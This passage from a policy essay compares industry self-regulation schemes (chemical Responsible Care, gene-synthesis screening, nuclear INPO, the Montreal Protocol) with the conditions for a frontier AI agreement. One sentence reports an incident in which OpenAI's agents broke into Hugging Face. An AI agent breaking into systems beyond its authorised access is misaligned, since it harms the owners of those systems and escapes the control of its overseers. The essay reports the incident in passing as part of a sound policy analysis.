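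Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the second model could easily have missed an effect because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. That paper, an early version of their study, found no average reduction in pollution. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither team found the promised improvement.

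The programme did better on accidents. Studying the same period, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. Accidents are expensive for the companies that have them, so members had their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing them. They had less reason to cut routine pollution, because neighbours bear much of the harm.

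From 2005 members had to obtain third-party certification, but this did not solve the pollution problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents. King and Lenox had recommended informed outsiders who could also impose penalties. The White House Accord repeats the weaker arrangement, providing for an outside audit but no penalty.

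### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, have experts review any match, and check who the customer is.

Customers who dislike the checks can go to a supplier outside the consortium. Screening also takes a growing share of a supplier's costs as DNA gets cheaper, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The voluntary system has spread a useful practice, but a determined customer could still find gaps in it.

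### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Five conditions recur in these cases, though none of them was always necessary.

| Case | Threat of domestic law | Profitable alternative | Few producers | Shared loss from one member's accident | Penalty for staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Strong in the US | Substitutes at higher prices | Yes | Some | Trade bans |
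| Chemical Weapons Convention | Some | Not needed | No | Some | Trade restrictions |
| Nuclear operators | Strong | More electricity to sell | Yes | Strong | Trouble with insurers |
| Responsible Care | Some | Little | No | Strong after Bhopal | None |
| DNA screening | Weak | None | Fairly few | Some | Almost none |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Growing in the US | Uncertain | Yes, for now | Weak so far | Almost none |

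American AI companies have more reason to expect domestic rules than they had a year ago, because new state laws are about to take effect and Democrats are about to control Congress. But the state fines are small, and Trump can veto a federal law he considers stifling. People who want a treaty disagree about whether the United States should act before China does. DuPont's history is a reason to act first, because American producers that had already lost business under domestic rules wanted the next rules to bind their foreign rivals too. Acting first is riskier with AI, since a lost lead may be harder to win back than a share of the aerosol market.

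AI companies have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes, but a slowdown would let the leading companies earn more from models they have already built. Compulsory testing could also favour the companies that are best at it, which is why Karpf suspects Anthropic's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe see such differences between companies as an opportunity for "coalitions of the green and the greedy". Governments can also limit how much companies profit, as Congress did when it taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had hoped to sell.

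Only about nine companies matter at or near the frontier, few enough to meet together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that rising costs could put frontier training out of reach of all but the richest companies and states. Open Chinese models lag only a short time behind the frontier, which suggests otherwise. A new maker of CFC substitutes had to build a factory costing hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a new AI company can start by downloading another developer's model weights.

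*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share a reputation, much as nuclear operators do, so a catastrophe at one would hurt all. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found some evidence for this mechanism in the chemical industry, where one company's accident did more harm to others after a major crisis than before. AI has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic. AI companies also compete for the same customers, so they can benefit from a rival's accident, whereas nuclear operators mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO.

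Newcomers may care less about the shared reputation. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which Altman supports, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework.

The most clearly missing condition is a penalty for staying outside an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to advanced chips as the reward for joining and keeping the rules. The United States now restricts Chinese companies' access to the best chips however carefully they behave, so the controls give them no reason to join an agreement. Supporters of the controls would answer that rewarding good behaviour is too risky when nobody can reliably check it.

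Companies could impose a milder penalty themselves by refusing to deal with developers that fail an inspection, although competition law might be an obstacle. They would also need an independent inspector. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern how companies run their models, concludes that some checks can't work under pure self-regulation because they depend on a trusted outside certifier. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need such certifiers and a regulator ready to act on their findings.
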